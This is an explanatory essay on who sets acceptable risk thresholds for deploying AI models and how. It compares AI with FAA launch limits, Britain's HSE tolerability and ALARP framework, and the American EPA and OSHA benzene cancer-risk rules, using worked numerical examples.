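# Acceptable risk thresholds for deploying AI models: who sets them and how they should differ

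## What a risk threshold is and who can set one

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before the people running an activity must stop it or make it safer. Regulators have long set such limits for nuclear plants, aircraft and rocket launches, but the practice is still new for artificial intelligence. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) still found no widely agreed criteria for setting that point.

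Meanwhile, companies keep releasing models, and with each release a company is in effect deciding that the model's risk is acceptable. Take a developer (the company that trains a model) whose new model is slightly better than existing tools at breaking into computer networks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate this kind of risk from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. To use invented numbers, suppose 50 criminal groups each try four times a year to shut down a large hospital network, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. That makes 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. If each does $500 million in damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If the new model raises the chance of success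 to 1.1 in 1,000, the expected number of successful attacks rises to 0.22 a year and the expected damage to $110 million.

If the developer releases the model, it accepts an average of one additional hospital shutdown every fifty years on behalf of people it will never meet, whether or not anyone in the company has calculated this rate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies necessarily accept some level of risk when they deploy a model. A written threshold only makes that level visible, so that others can dispute it.

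Real estimates are much rougher than this one. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI systems of 2025 raised the risk in seven of them. But they consulted a panel of human experts on only one of the nine, and used language models to simulate experts at larger scale. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

### The vocabulary

In this field, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. In the hospital example, it is 0.02 attacks a year. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. If the developer's filters and account bans halve the model's help to attackers, the residual risk is 0.21 attacks a year, of which the model contributes 0.01.

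Individual risk is the chance that one particular exposed person is harmed, per year or per lifetime, and societal risk is the chance of a single event that harms many people at once. The two can differ greatly for the same hazard. Suppose that, without safeguards, the additional attacks always hit the same hospital network, which serves a million people, and that each attack leads to 100 deaths. Each patient's added risk of death is two in a million a year, which seems negligible, but the region's added risk of losing 100 people in one event is one in fifty a year. Regulators often limit the two separately. Koessler and colleagues report that many have converged on an individual limit of one in a million a year, while their limits for an event that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million a year to one in a hundred billion.

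Regulators distinguish between "tolerable" and "acceptable" risks. A tolerable risk is one that people put up with for the sake of a benefit, provided that someone keeps it under review and reduces it where practicable. British law imposes this condition through the duty to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A broadly acceptable risk is low enough that regulators do not usually demand further reduction. One activity can therefore have two thresholds. It must stop if its risk is above the upper threshold, but it need not be made safer if its risk is below the lower one.

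Because the risks of AI are hard to estimate, companies and legislators mostly use proxies for them. AI companies mainly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. A compute threshold is a limit on the computing power used in training. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Computing power is easier to measure than ability, and ability is easier to measure than harm, but the easier measures are less directly related to harm.

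The hospital example shows how a stand-in can fail. Suppose the model stays the same, but its release draws in 25 new groups of attackers. The 75 groups now make 300 attempts a year, resulting in an average of 0.33 successful attacks a year. The marginal risk has risen from 0.02 to 0.13 successful attacks a year, more than six times as much, and no test of the model's abilities would detect the increase.

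Koessler and colleagues nonetheless recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk thresholds to help decide where to set them. They say risk estimates are still unreliable, and they worry that a company that must stay below a risk threshold has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. That advice dates from 2024, and little has happened since to overturn it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best available method. The paper notes that nuclear and aerospace engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system may fail, but nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose model.

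### What a complete threshold specifies

Nobody could check a release against a limit such as "no more than a 1% chance of a serious cyberattack", because it leaves open what harm counts, over what period, to whom, and compared with what.

A risk threshold has to specify a unit of harm, such as deaths or dollars, and which harms it covers. A threshold that covers only ransomware should be lower than one that covers all cyberattacks, because ransomware accounts for only part of the total harm. The threshold also needs a rule for how directly the model must cause a harm for it to count. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one option, counting only direct effects, which would include harm done by criminals who use the model but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

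The period matters because a 1% chance each year comes to nearly 10% over a decade. A short period can also miss slow harms. Twelve months suits a company's business cycle, but a group using a model to develop a biological weapon may need several years.

A risk threshold also specifies which people it covers. American nuclear regulators apply their individual limit to people within one mile of a plant and their societal limit to the population within fifty miles. A developer that sells worldwide has no such boundary, so its threshold may have to cover everyone.

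The baseline causes the most difficulty for AI. Koessler and colleagues want increases in risk stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The larger problem is choosing what to compare with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world in which attackers use no language models, but adds that no such baseline exists for loss of control over an AI system. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models that anyone can download, compares a new release with existing tools and rival models, on the ground that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get.

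That argument is sound for any one release but fails when developers apply it repeatedly. Suppose ten models come out in turn, and each raises the risk of a hospital attack by 10% over the one before, the most the test allows. The yearly figure climbs from 0.2 to 0.52 without anyone breaking a rule. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as especially dangerous for downloadable models, which developers cannot take back. Comparing every model with a baseline from a fixed date would prevent this drift. The comparison with rivals could still inform a decision, but it could not be the limit.

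### The rocket-launch limit

The American rules for commercial rocket launches specify nearly all of these parts. Before 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, applied three separate limits of 30 in a million, one each for falling debris, toxic release and the blast wave from an explosion. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the new limit of 100 in a million raised the total by only about a ninth, even though it is more than three times each old limit. The main change is that an operator can now divide the total among the three hazards in any proportion. A rocket with a debris risk of 80 in a million and almost no other risk would have failed the old test, but it passes the new one.

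These figures are expected casualties per launch, not probabilities. A limit of 1 in 10,000 allows either a one-in-10,000 chance of a single casualty or a one-in-a-million chance of a hundred. The FAA therefore has further requirements for events that could injure many people at once. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes pending proposals to change how operators show they meet these further requirements.

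Rounding also affects how much risk a threshold allows. The FAA states its limit to one significant figure, so a calculated risk of 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. ACTA, a company that commented on the draft, objected that this amounted to raising the limit by half. The FAA replied that nobody can calculate the risk precisely enough for the difference to mean anything. It gave the example of the Delta II rocket, which had flown 227 times. Valid methods still put its chance of failure on a single launch anywhere from under 2% to over 4%. The FAA seems right about the precision, but it did not have to round in the operator's favour. ACTA had proposed a limit of 9 in 100,000, which would have avoided this.

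A later rule, Part 450, now governs all American launches, as the FAA (2026) announced in March. It keeps the limit of 1 in 10,000 but treats different groups of people separately. Under *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, no member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty in any one launch. Staff of neighbouring launch operations may face ten times that risk, and their collective limit is twice the public's. People in aircraft fall under a separate rule.

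The period is the weakest part of this threshold, because a limit per launch does not cap the risk per year. In 2014, a presentation by the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety defended the figure of 1 in 10,000 partly by arguing that, under the conditions of the time, launches would pose a third of the yearly risk that ordinary aviation poses to people on the ground. Traffic has grown since then, and Walsh, in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*, reports 204 authorised operations in fiscal 2025 and a forecast of 507 a year by 2036. If every operation ran at the limit, the expected toll would rise from one casualty in 49 years to one in 20, with no change to the rule.

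Until June 2026, the FAA let no more than 6,412 aircraft cross the outer parts of debris hazard areas in any twelve months, which gave 95% confidence of no fatal accident in 80 years. Head (2026) reported in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* that the agency then dropped this cap. The inner parts are still closed, but the yearly risk now depends on how many rockets fly and how many aircraft cross the outer parts.

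The baseline risk for a rocket launch is easy to set because launch debris can't hit anyone if nobody launches. A developer whose model helps with attacks that were already happening can't assume a baseline of zero.

### Who can set a threshold

In the rocket case, Congress told the FAA to regulate only as far as public safety requires, and the FAA chose the numerical risk threshold. Seven companies and two individuals commented on the draft. People under the flight path also had the right to comment, but hardly any did.

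For AI the candidates are more numerous:

- The developer decides whether to release a model and with which safeguards, so its limit applies wherever nobody else has set one.
- The deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use for itself or its customers, can turn a model down or restrict the tasks it performs.
- A regulator can write a numerical limit, demand evidence that a company meets it and, where the law allows, refuse permission.
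- A legislature can ban a use outright, write a limit into statute, or give a regulator the power to do so.
- A court can find, usually after the harm, that a company took more risk than the law permits, and order it to pay or to stop.
- An insurer can raise its price, attach conditions or refuse cover, which amounts to a veto over any business that cannot operate uninsured.
- The exposed people can refuse a product if they know about it and have an alternative, and otherwise they can vote, protest or sue.

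Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate of these. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, not the manufacturers. But regulators don't have all the knowledge they need on their own. Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and which targets are weak, so the hospital estimate needs information from both.

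The right limit also depends on who uses the model. Individuals, firms, operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water, and national security bodies may all use the same one, and a limit that suits individuals may be far too loose for infrastructure operators. Two questions help to distinguish these cases. The first is whether the people at risk chose their exposure, meaning that they knew of it and could have refused without unreasonable hardship (theorists of consent disagree about how much more a real choice requires). The second is who bears the harm, and whether it falls lightly on many people or heavily on a few. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can stop using it, and will personally suffer most of the consequences of bad advice. The patients in the hospital network never dealt with the developer, and if the additional attack happens, they bear the worst of it while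 the model's benefits go mainly to its users.

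## British nuclear power and the tolerability framework

Britain's system for setting risk limits grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor planned for the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, reported in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain and then also licensed nuclear plants, publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate.

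HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) was the result. HSE wrote it for general readers, although many experts at the time thought the public either could not grasp numerical risks or did not want to hear about them. HSE held that experts alone should not decide whether a risk is tolerable, because the decision also belongs to the people who bear it. It left Parliament and the public to decide whether nuclear power was worth its risks. HSE revised the document in 1992, after a second inquiry in which Michael Barnes examined plans for a station at Hinkley Point.

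HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) then extended the framework to every industry HSE regulates. The framework is still in use. HSE (2025) is reviewing the guidance it gives inspectors but does not intend to change the underlying principles. A separate body, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), now licenses nuclear plants.

### Three regions and their figures

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two thresholds to divide risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. An activity in the unacceptable region must become safer or stop, whatever its benefits, unless exceptional reasons justify keeping it. An activity in the tolerable region may continue if its risks are kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

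The boundaries between the regions are based on a person's yearly risk of death. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. For both groups, a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

HSE took these figures from risks that people already ran. For workers, it looked for the highest risk that large groups ordinarily accepted in any British industry. Offshore oil workers, miners at the coalface and roofers had roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at work each year. HSE treated fishermen, and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots, as exceptions because their risks were higher. It reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, which gave 1 in 10,000, about the same as the risk of dying in a traffic accident. It chose 1 in a million as the lower threshold because that was roughly the risk of dying from an electric shock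 at home, a risk that does not change how people behave.

The reasoning is weaker for the public than for workers. The factor of ten is a judgement and was not derived from the accident figures. Traffic is also a generous comparison, because most people who face that risk benefit from the roads. HSE itself observed that people want the risks others impose on them to be far lower than those they accept for themselves.

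Barnes proposed a stricter figure of 1 in 100,000 for people living near Hinkley Point. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit of what people would tolerate from any large industrial plant, but it adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because a new station could meet it. Barnes also wanted a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to a plant's workers. HSE declined because an operator could lower the average without making anyone safer, by counting staff who never go near the radiation. A limit on the average risk to an AI company's users would have the same flaw.

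HSE calls these figures guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense". They are not law, and they apply only to risks of death. They also rarely affect decisions, because HSE set the limits with the hardest activities to control in mind, and most industries do much better. In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction, all less than a tenth of the upper limit for workers.

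HSE may still act on a risk that falls below the lower threshold. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, but HSE took action against landlords who endangered their tenants, many of them young, by skipping cheap safety checks.

### How ALARP works

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 imposes the duty to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, but the meaning of that duty comes from an older case about a miner's death, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949). The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may omit a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

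Under ALARP, the operator must take a precaution even if it costs more than its benefits are worth, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to them. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the precaution only if its benefits exceeded its costs. The operator also bears the burden of proof, so it must take the precaution unless it can show gross disproportion. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

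Most decisions involve no calculation. The operator starts with good practice, meaning standards HSE has recognised as satisfying the law, usually after discussion with employers, unions and safety specialists. HSE expects operators to meet these standards regardless of their own risk estimates. If good practice is to fit a guard on a machine, the operator must fit one even if the machine runs for only a few minutes.

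Where good practice is missing or inadequate, the operator must work from first principles. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, reduced this to two questions for major chemical sites: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator lists the further measures available and adopts each one unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It can count the cost of buying, running and maintaining the measure, and any output lost because of it, but must subtract savings, such as those from reduced damage to the plant. It cannot justify rejecting a measure by saying that it is short of money.

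The courts have never said how large a disproportion counts as gross, and HSE has not fixed a formula, so its inspectors have used rules of thumb. According to its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE told the Sizewell B inquiry that costs could reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous sites, gave similar multiples of at least 1, and perhaps 2, for risks close to the broadly acceptable level, and at least 10 at the upper limit. The pipeline operators' association, UKOPA, published a draft summary of HSE's views, *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), which calls this multiple the disproportion factor. The operator divides the cost of a measure by its benefits, and may leave the measure out only if the result is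 higher than the factor.

### A worked example

Suppose a chemical site has 20 neighbours, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying from a toxic leak, which is the upper limit for the public. A new shut-off valve would cost £300,000, last 25 years and halve the risk. Without it, leaks would kill an average of 0.002 people a year, or one person every 500 years. The valve would prevent half of those deaths, or 0.025 over its lifetime.

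To compare this with £300,000, the operator needs a value for a prevented death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the total cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. In 2001, HSE used £1 million and explained that this meant the average person would pay about £10 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each do so, together they pay £1 million and prevent one death on average, so such figures are not the price of any particular person's life.

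At the current figure, the valve's benefit is 0.025 × £2,264,000, or £56,600. Its cost is 5.3 times as much. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but at the upper limit the disproportion factor is at least 10, so the operator has to fit it. (HSE also discounts future benefits, which would lower this one by about a sixth and raise the ratio to 6.4.)

Suppose a second site has 2,000 neighbours, each with a risk of 1 in a million. Leaks there also kill 0.002 people a year, and the same valve would prevent the same number of deaths. But the factor is only 1 or 2, so the operator does not have to spend more than about £113,000 and can leave the valve out. In effect, HSE's method requires more spending to prevent a death among a few people at high risk than among many at low risk.

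The result depends heavily on the risk estimate. HSE warned its inspectors that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If leaks at the first site are ten times rarer than estimated, the benefit falls to £5,660, the cost is 53 times the benefit, and the operator no longer has to fit the valve. An operator trying to avoid the expense therefore has more to gain from a low risk estimate than from arguing about the disproportion factor. HSE tells operators to repeat the calculation with different assumptions. It does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument, or as a reason to fall below good practice.

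### Equity, utility and technology

HSE's framework combines three kinds of criteria that other regulators have often used separately. An equity-based criterion guarantees everyone a minimum level of protection, usually by capping the risk to any individual. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls, whatever the circumstances.

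HSE thought that none of these three approaches worked everywhere on its own. A cap on individual risk pushes regulators towards worst-case assumptions, which exaggerate the danger and can lead to heavy spending for little gain. A cost-benefit comparison sets no limit on the risk to any one person and ignores moral objections to an activity. A best-technology rule ignores cost. In HSE's example, it would require furniture makers to keep their factories as clean as those that make medicines.

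The combined framework bases its upper limit on equity. Below that limit, decisions rest mostly on utility, with a bias towards safety, and good practice brings in technology at every level. The disproportion factor also brings some equity into the cost comparison, which is why the 20 heavily exposed neighbours get their valve and the 2,000 others do not. The framework leaves a lot to judgement. HSE acknowledged in its guidance for chemical sites that it was still unclear how the factor should rise between the lower and upper thresholds.

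### Limits misread as targets

An operator that gets a risk down to the limit of 1 in 10,000 still has to look for ways to reduce it. HSE wrote in its 1992 revision that employers had a legal duty to do better, "not just to stick at the level which is regarded as just tolerable". Its guidance for chemical sites required a specific justification for any risk in the tolerable region, and a more thorough one the closer the risk came to the upper limit. At the site with 20 neighbours, the valve reduces each person's risk to 1 in 20,000, and the operator then has to ask the same two questions again.

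In the nuclear industry, the recent complaint is that people treat the lower threshold as the target. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) objects to an ONR target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation dose that a nuclear site gives the public, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts from all sources. The government thinks the target leads regulators to demand expensive upgrades with no benefit to health. In 1992 HSE equated a yearly dose of 1 millisievert with a risk of death of about 1 in 20,000 a year. On that basis, the risk at the ONR's target is 1 in a million, which is the broadly acceptable level, and the risk from the average dose is about 1 in 7,700, which is above the upper limit for the public.

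Its view draws on the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which blames the erosion of the ALARP principle for steady rises in the costs of designing, building and running nuclear facilities. Some of the taskforce's evidence concerns duplicated licensing rather than ALARP. At Winfrith, a change of regulators delayed the removal of asbestos from an old reactor by a year, at a cost of about £8.5 million, because the operator suddenly needed a licence that its contractor already had. Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against a new station beside Sizewell B, rejects the taskforce's wider complaint. Its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) argues that the ONR already balances safety and cost reasonably well.

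HSE's wording leaves room for this dispute. In 1992 it wrote that regulators need not ask for improvements below the lower threshold, but in 2001 it added that operators must still reduce such risks wherever reasonably practicable. A cautious operator could take this to mean that it must keep reducing risk indefinitely, although HSE also tells its inspectors that ALARP does not entitle them to demand every possible control.

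Lawyers also disagree about the gross disproportion test. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, cites a later case, Baker v Quantum, in which a judge called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. The taskforce wanted to replace it with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. In March 2026 the government said it would define gross disproportion in law for nuclear employers and aimed to settle the change by the end of the year. If the definition brought the factor close to 1, a nuclear operator in the position of the first chemical site would no longer have to fit the valve.

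### ALARP and frontier models

HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* reserves the detailed ALARP tests for unusual work without established good practice and for work that could cause a disaster. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, arguably meet both conditions.

A developer could ask itself HSE's two questions. In the earlier hospital example, a model adds 0.02 successful attacks a year, each attack leads to 100 deaths, and the developer's filters and account bans halve the model's contribution. Those safeguards prevent one death a year, which HSE would value at about £2.3 million. Without them, each patient's added risk is 2 in a million, close to the broadly acceptable level. Even with a disproportion factor of 2, the developer would have to spend up to £4.5 million a year on the safeguards. The ceiling should be higher, because this sum leaves out the financial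 damage and HSE gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once (it has a separate limit for those that kill 50 or more).

This calculation depends on the example's assumption that the safeguards prevent half of the added attacks. If they prevented only 5%, the spending that ALARP requires would fall to a tenth. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from the records of many similar valves, but developers have much less evidence about their safeguards, and attackers look for ways around a filter.

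Adding safeguards helps less than it seems to if they share weaknesses. HSE noted in 1992 that separate teams writing software for the same task sometimes made similar mistakes, so a back-up program could fail together with the original. Safeguards that developers build from similar models and data may well have this problem too.

ALARP can still be used when risk estimates are poor, however, because British nuclear regulation never relied heavily on such estimates. Inspectors found cost-benefit analysis of only limited use in assessing reactor designs, partly because nobody could estimate the worst accidents accurately enough. HSE also could not calculate how often a particular plant's staff would misunderstand what the reactor was doing, as happened at Three Mile Island. Instead, it judged that human error and other hard-to-measure factors would raise the chance of a large release less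 than tenfold. Inspectors relied mainly on engineering standards and the power to withhold a licence from a plant that did not meet them.

Frontier AI has little settled good practice of this kind. Under HSE's rules, a standard that a few employers have adopted becomes binding only after HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. If the same rule applied to AI, one developer's unusually strict safeguards would not bind its rivals until a regulator endorsed them. Building a consensus also takes time, and developers often replace their models within months. A regulator would probably do better to recognise procedures that can outlast any one model, such as testing by outsiders before release, than to recognise particular filters.

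The burden of proof is easier to apply to AI. For a new technology, HSE expects operators to follow existing good practice and then adopt further measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE told its inspectors to take a precautionary approach where serious harm was plausible and the evidence was too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule a measure out. Under this rule, an AI developer could not drop a safeguard because nobody had measured its benefit. The rule is less helpful for choosing among dozens of possible safeguards, because that still requires at least a rough idea of what each one costs and achieves.

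Under HSE's approach, a rail operator does not have to consider that higher fares might push some passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, because fares are only one of many things that affect how people travel. HSE thought the government should weigh such effects. The same reasoning would apply if an AI developer argued that delaying a model to make it safer would send customers to a less careful rival. The developer would still have to make its own model as safe as reasonably practicable, and a government would decide whether competition justified an exception.

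ALARP also presupposes an upper limit, and HSE's limit for individuals fits AI badly. The hospital patients' added risk is one-fiftieth of the limit for the public, even though a single attack would kill a hundred of them. But HSE can class an activity as unacceptable without a numerical limit if nobody can find a control measure they trust to work in practice. In 1967, Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a chemical once used in dyes, because it is a potent cause of cancer and very hard to contain. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people and no known safeguard reliably prevented it, the same reasoning would rule out its release, whatever its benefits.

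## The American benzene rule and the one-in-a-million standard

HSE published its limits so the public could judge them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated cancer-causing air pollutants for more than a decade without saying how much cancer risk was acceptable, until a court required it to.

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress told EPA to set limits on hazardous air pollutants that provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". This standard works for a poison that is harmless below some dose, because the regulator can set the limit well below that dose. But for most carcinogens, scientists could not find any dose that was certainly harmless. Taken literally, the law seemed to require zero emissions of these carcinogens, which would have closed whole industries.

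### The vinyl chloride decision

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, causes a rare liver cancer. In 1976 EPA estimated that uncontrolled plants caused up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. It based its limits on the best available controls, which would cut emissions by 95%. EPA said it could require no further cuts if the cost of closing the industry would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit of removing the remaining risk. This resembles the British ALARP test, but with no upper limit on the remaining risk.

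An environmental group sued, and EPA settled by proposing stricter limits in 1977. It took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal, citing cost and the lack of better technology. Another group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to rule that EPA could not consider cost at all and had to set the limit at zero.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), eleven judges rejected both positions. Judge Robert Bork wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", so EPA did not have to ban all emissions. But EPA had never decided whether the emissions it allowed were safe. At the hearing, the court had asked EPA's lawyer about a hypothetical pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The lawyer answered that EPA could set the limit at 99 parts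 per million if plants could not feasibly go lower.

The court required two steps instead. EPA must first decide what risk is acceptable based on health alone. It must then add a margin of safety, and may consider cost and technology when doing so. Cost can therefore limit how far EPA goes below the acceptable level, but cannot justify exceeding it. If EPA finds no level acceptable, it must set the limit at zero.

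The judges left the acceptable level to EPA. Their only guidance was to consider "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live", and they gave driving and breathing city air as examples. EPA's *Risk Assessment Methodologies* points out that people may accept the risk of driving partly because cars are useful, but the court had barred EPA from considering usefulness in the first step. The objection is fair, and it applies to any limit said to rest on health alone. Still, a separate first step forces the agency to state the remaining risk and defend it before anyone argues about money.

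### The two steps applied to benzene

EPA first used the method on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1988) proposed four definitions of acceptable risk for public comment: a case-by-case judgement, one cancer a year from each type of source, or a lifetime risk to the most exposed person of either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Most comments favoured either the case-by-case judgement or the 1-in-a-million limit. The final rule, EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), combined elements of all four.

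In step one, EPA imagines a person who breathes the highest modelled concentration near a plant for 24 hours a day over 70 years. If that person's added risk of cancer is no more than about 1 in 10,000, EPA presumes the risk is acceptable. EPA also weighs the expected number of cancers, the strength of the evidence and any other illnesses the pollutant causes, so the figure is not "a rigid line".

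In step two, EPA sets the legal limit that plants must meet. It tries to bring as many people as possible to a lifetime risk of 1 in a million or less, but it also considers cost and feasibility.

EPA's estimates for the four types of source it assessed were:

| Source of benzene | Highest lifetime risk before the decision | Highest lifetime risk after it | Expected cancers after it |
|---|---|---|---|
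| Vents at ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 | Unchanged | 1 in about 300 years |
| Storage tanks | Between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 25 years |
| Plants recovering by-products from coke-making | 7 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 years |
| Equipment leaks | 6 in 10,000 | Unchanged | 1 in 5 years |

Two of the four ended up above 1 in 10,000, and EPA accepted both. It argued that its emission figures for coke plants and equipment leaks were too high, so the true risks were probably close to the benchmark. That may well be right, but EPA had no better estimate for the leaks. A flexible limit lets a regulator correct for bad data, but also makes it easier to approve risks that would be expensive to reduce.

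In step two, EPA rejected only very expensive precautions. Further controls on storage tanks would have cost $1.2 million a year and prevented one cancer every 100 years, or $120 million per cancer. For the vents, the figure was about $100 million. ALARP would not have required these controls either. HSE values a prevented death at about £2.3 million, and even ten times that is far below both figures.

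### One in a million is not a general cut-off

EPA has no single de minimis level, meaning a level below which a risk is too small to regulate, although people often describe 1 in a million that way. According to the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*, EPA has repeatedly refused to adopt one figure for all its programmes. In the benzene rule, its goal was to keep the risk at or below 1 in a million for as many people as possible, and about 300,000 people near coke plants still faced a higher risk.

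The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose the one-in-a-million figure without deriving it from the biology of cancer. In 1973 it proposed a limit of 1 in 100 million for residues of cancer-causing drugs in meat and other animal products, a figure two statisticians had suggested in 1961. It changed the limit to 1 in a million after public comments. For industrial chemicals in fish, which are hard to remove, it accepted 1 in 10,000.

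Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated land, generally treats a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as acceptable after a cleanup. Officials start from 1 in a million and may relax that target for reasons such as technical difficulty, whereas under the benzene rule EPA starts from 1 in 10,000 and tightens it.

EPA wrote in 1989 that the benzene method did not apply to Superfund or its other programmes, because the court had based it on the wording of one section of the Clean Air Act. Travis (1988) had already argued against this position, saying that a common scale, adjusted for the number of people exposed, would be fairer. Regulatory practice varied considerably. In a survey that the National Academies attribute to Travis and a co-author, 70% of the carcinogens studied still carried a lifetime risk above 1 in a million after regulation, and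 30% carried one above 1 in 10,000.

American law also has a separate de minimis doctrine, which sets no fixed number. Courts usually let an agency ignore trivial risks unless Congress has ruled this out. Congress did so in the Delaney Clause of 1958, which bans food additives that cause cancer in animals, and later passed a similar ban for colourings. The FDA nevertheless approved two cosmetic dyes, one of which had an estimated lifetime risk of at most 1 in 19 billion. If every American had used that dye for life, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.01. In Public Citizen v. Young (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the risk was trivial but held that the law's wording allowed no exceptions. In Les v. Reilly (1992), another appeals court ruled the same way on traces of pesticide in processed food. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996.

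A legislature can also write the risk threshold into law. In 1990 Congress allowed EPA to stop regulating a category of plants that emit carcinogens only if no plant in the category exposes anyone to a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in a million.

### "Significant risk" at work

A case about workers' exposure to benzene had already reached the Supreme Court. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had not shown that leukaemia occurred at 10 parts per million. It relied instead on its general policy for carcinogens, which was to assume that no dose is safe and set the lowest feasible limit.

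The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four, but no opinion won a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, held that OSHA must find a "significant risk" before it can regulate. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that if regularly inhaling petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

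The two examples differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. Only three justices signed that part of the opinion. OSHA still followed Stevens's language in its later rules, as a casebook on the H2O platform notes. The agency's benchmark became a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working life.

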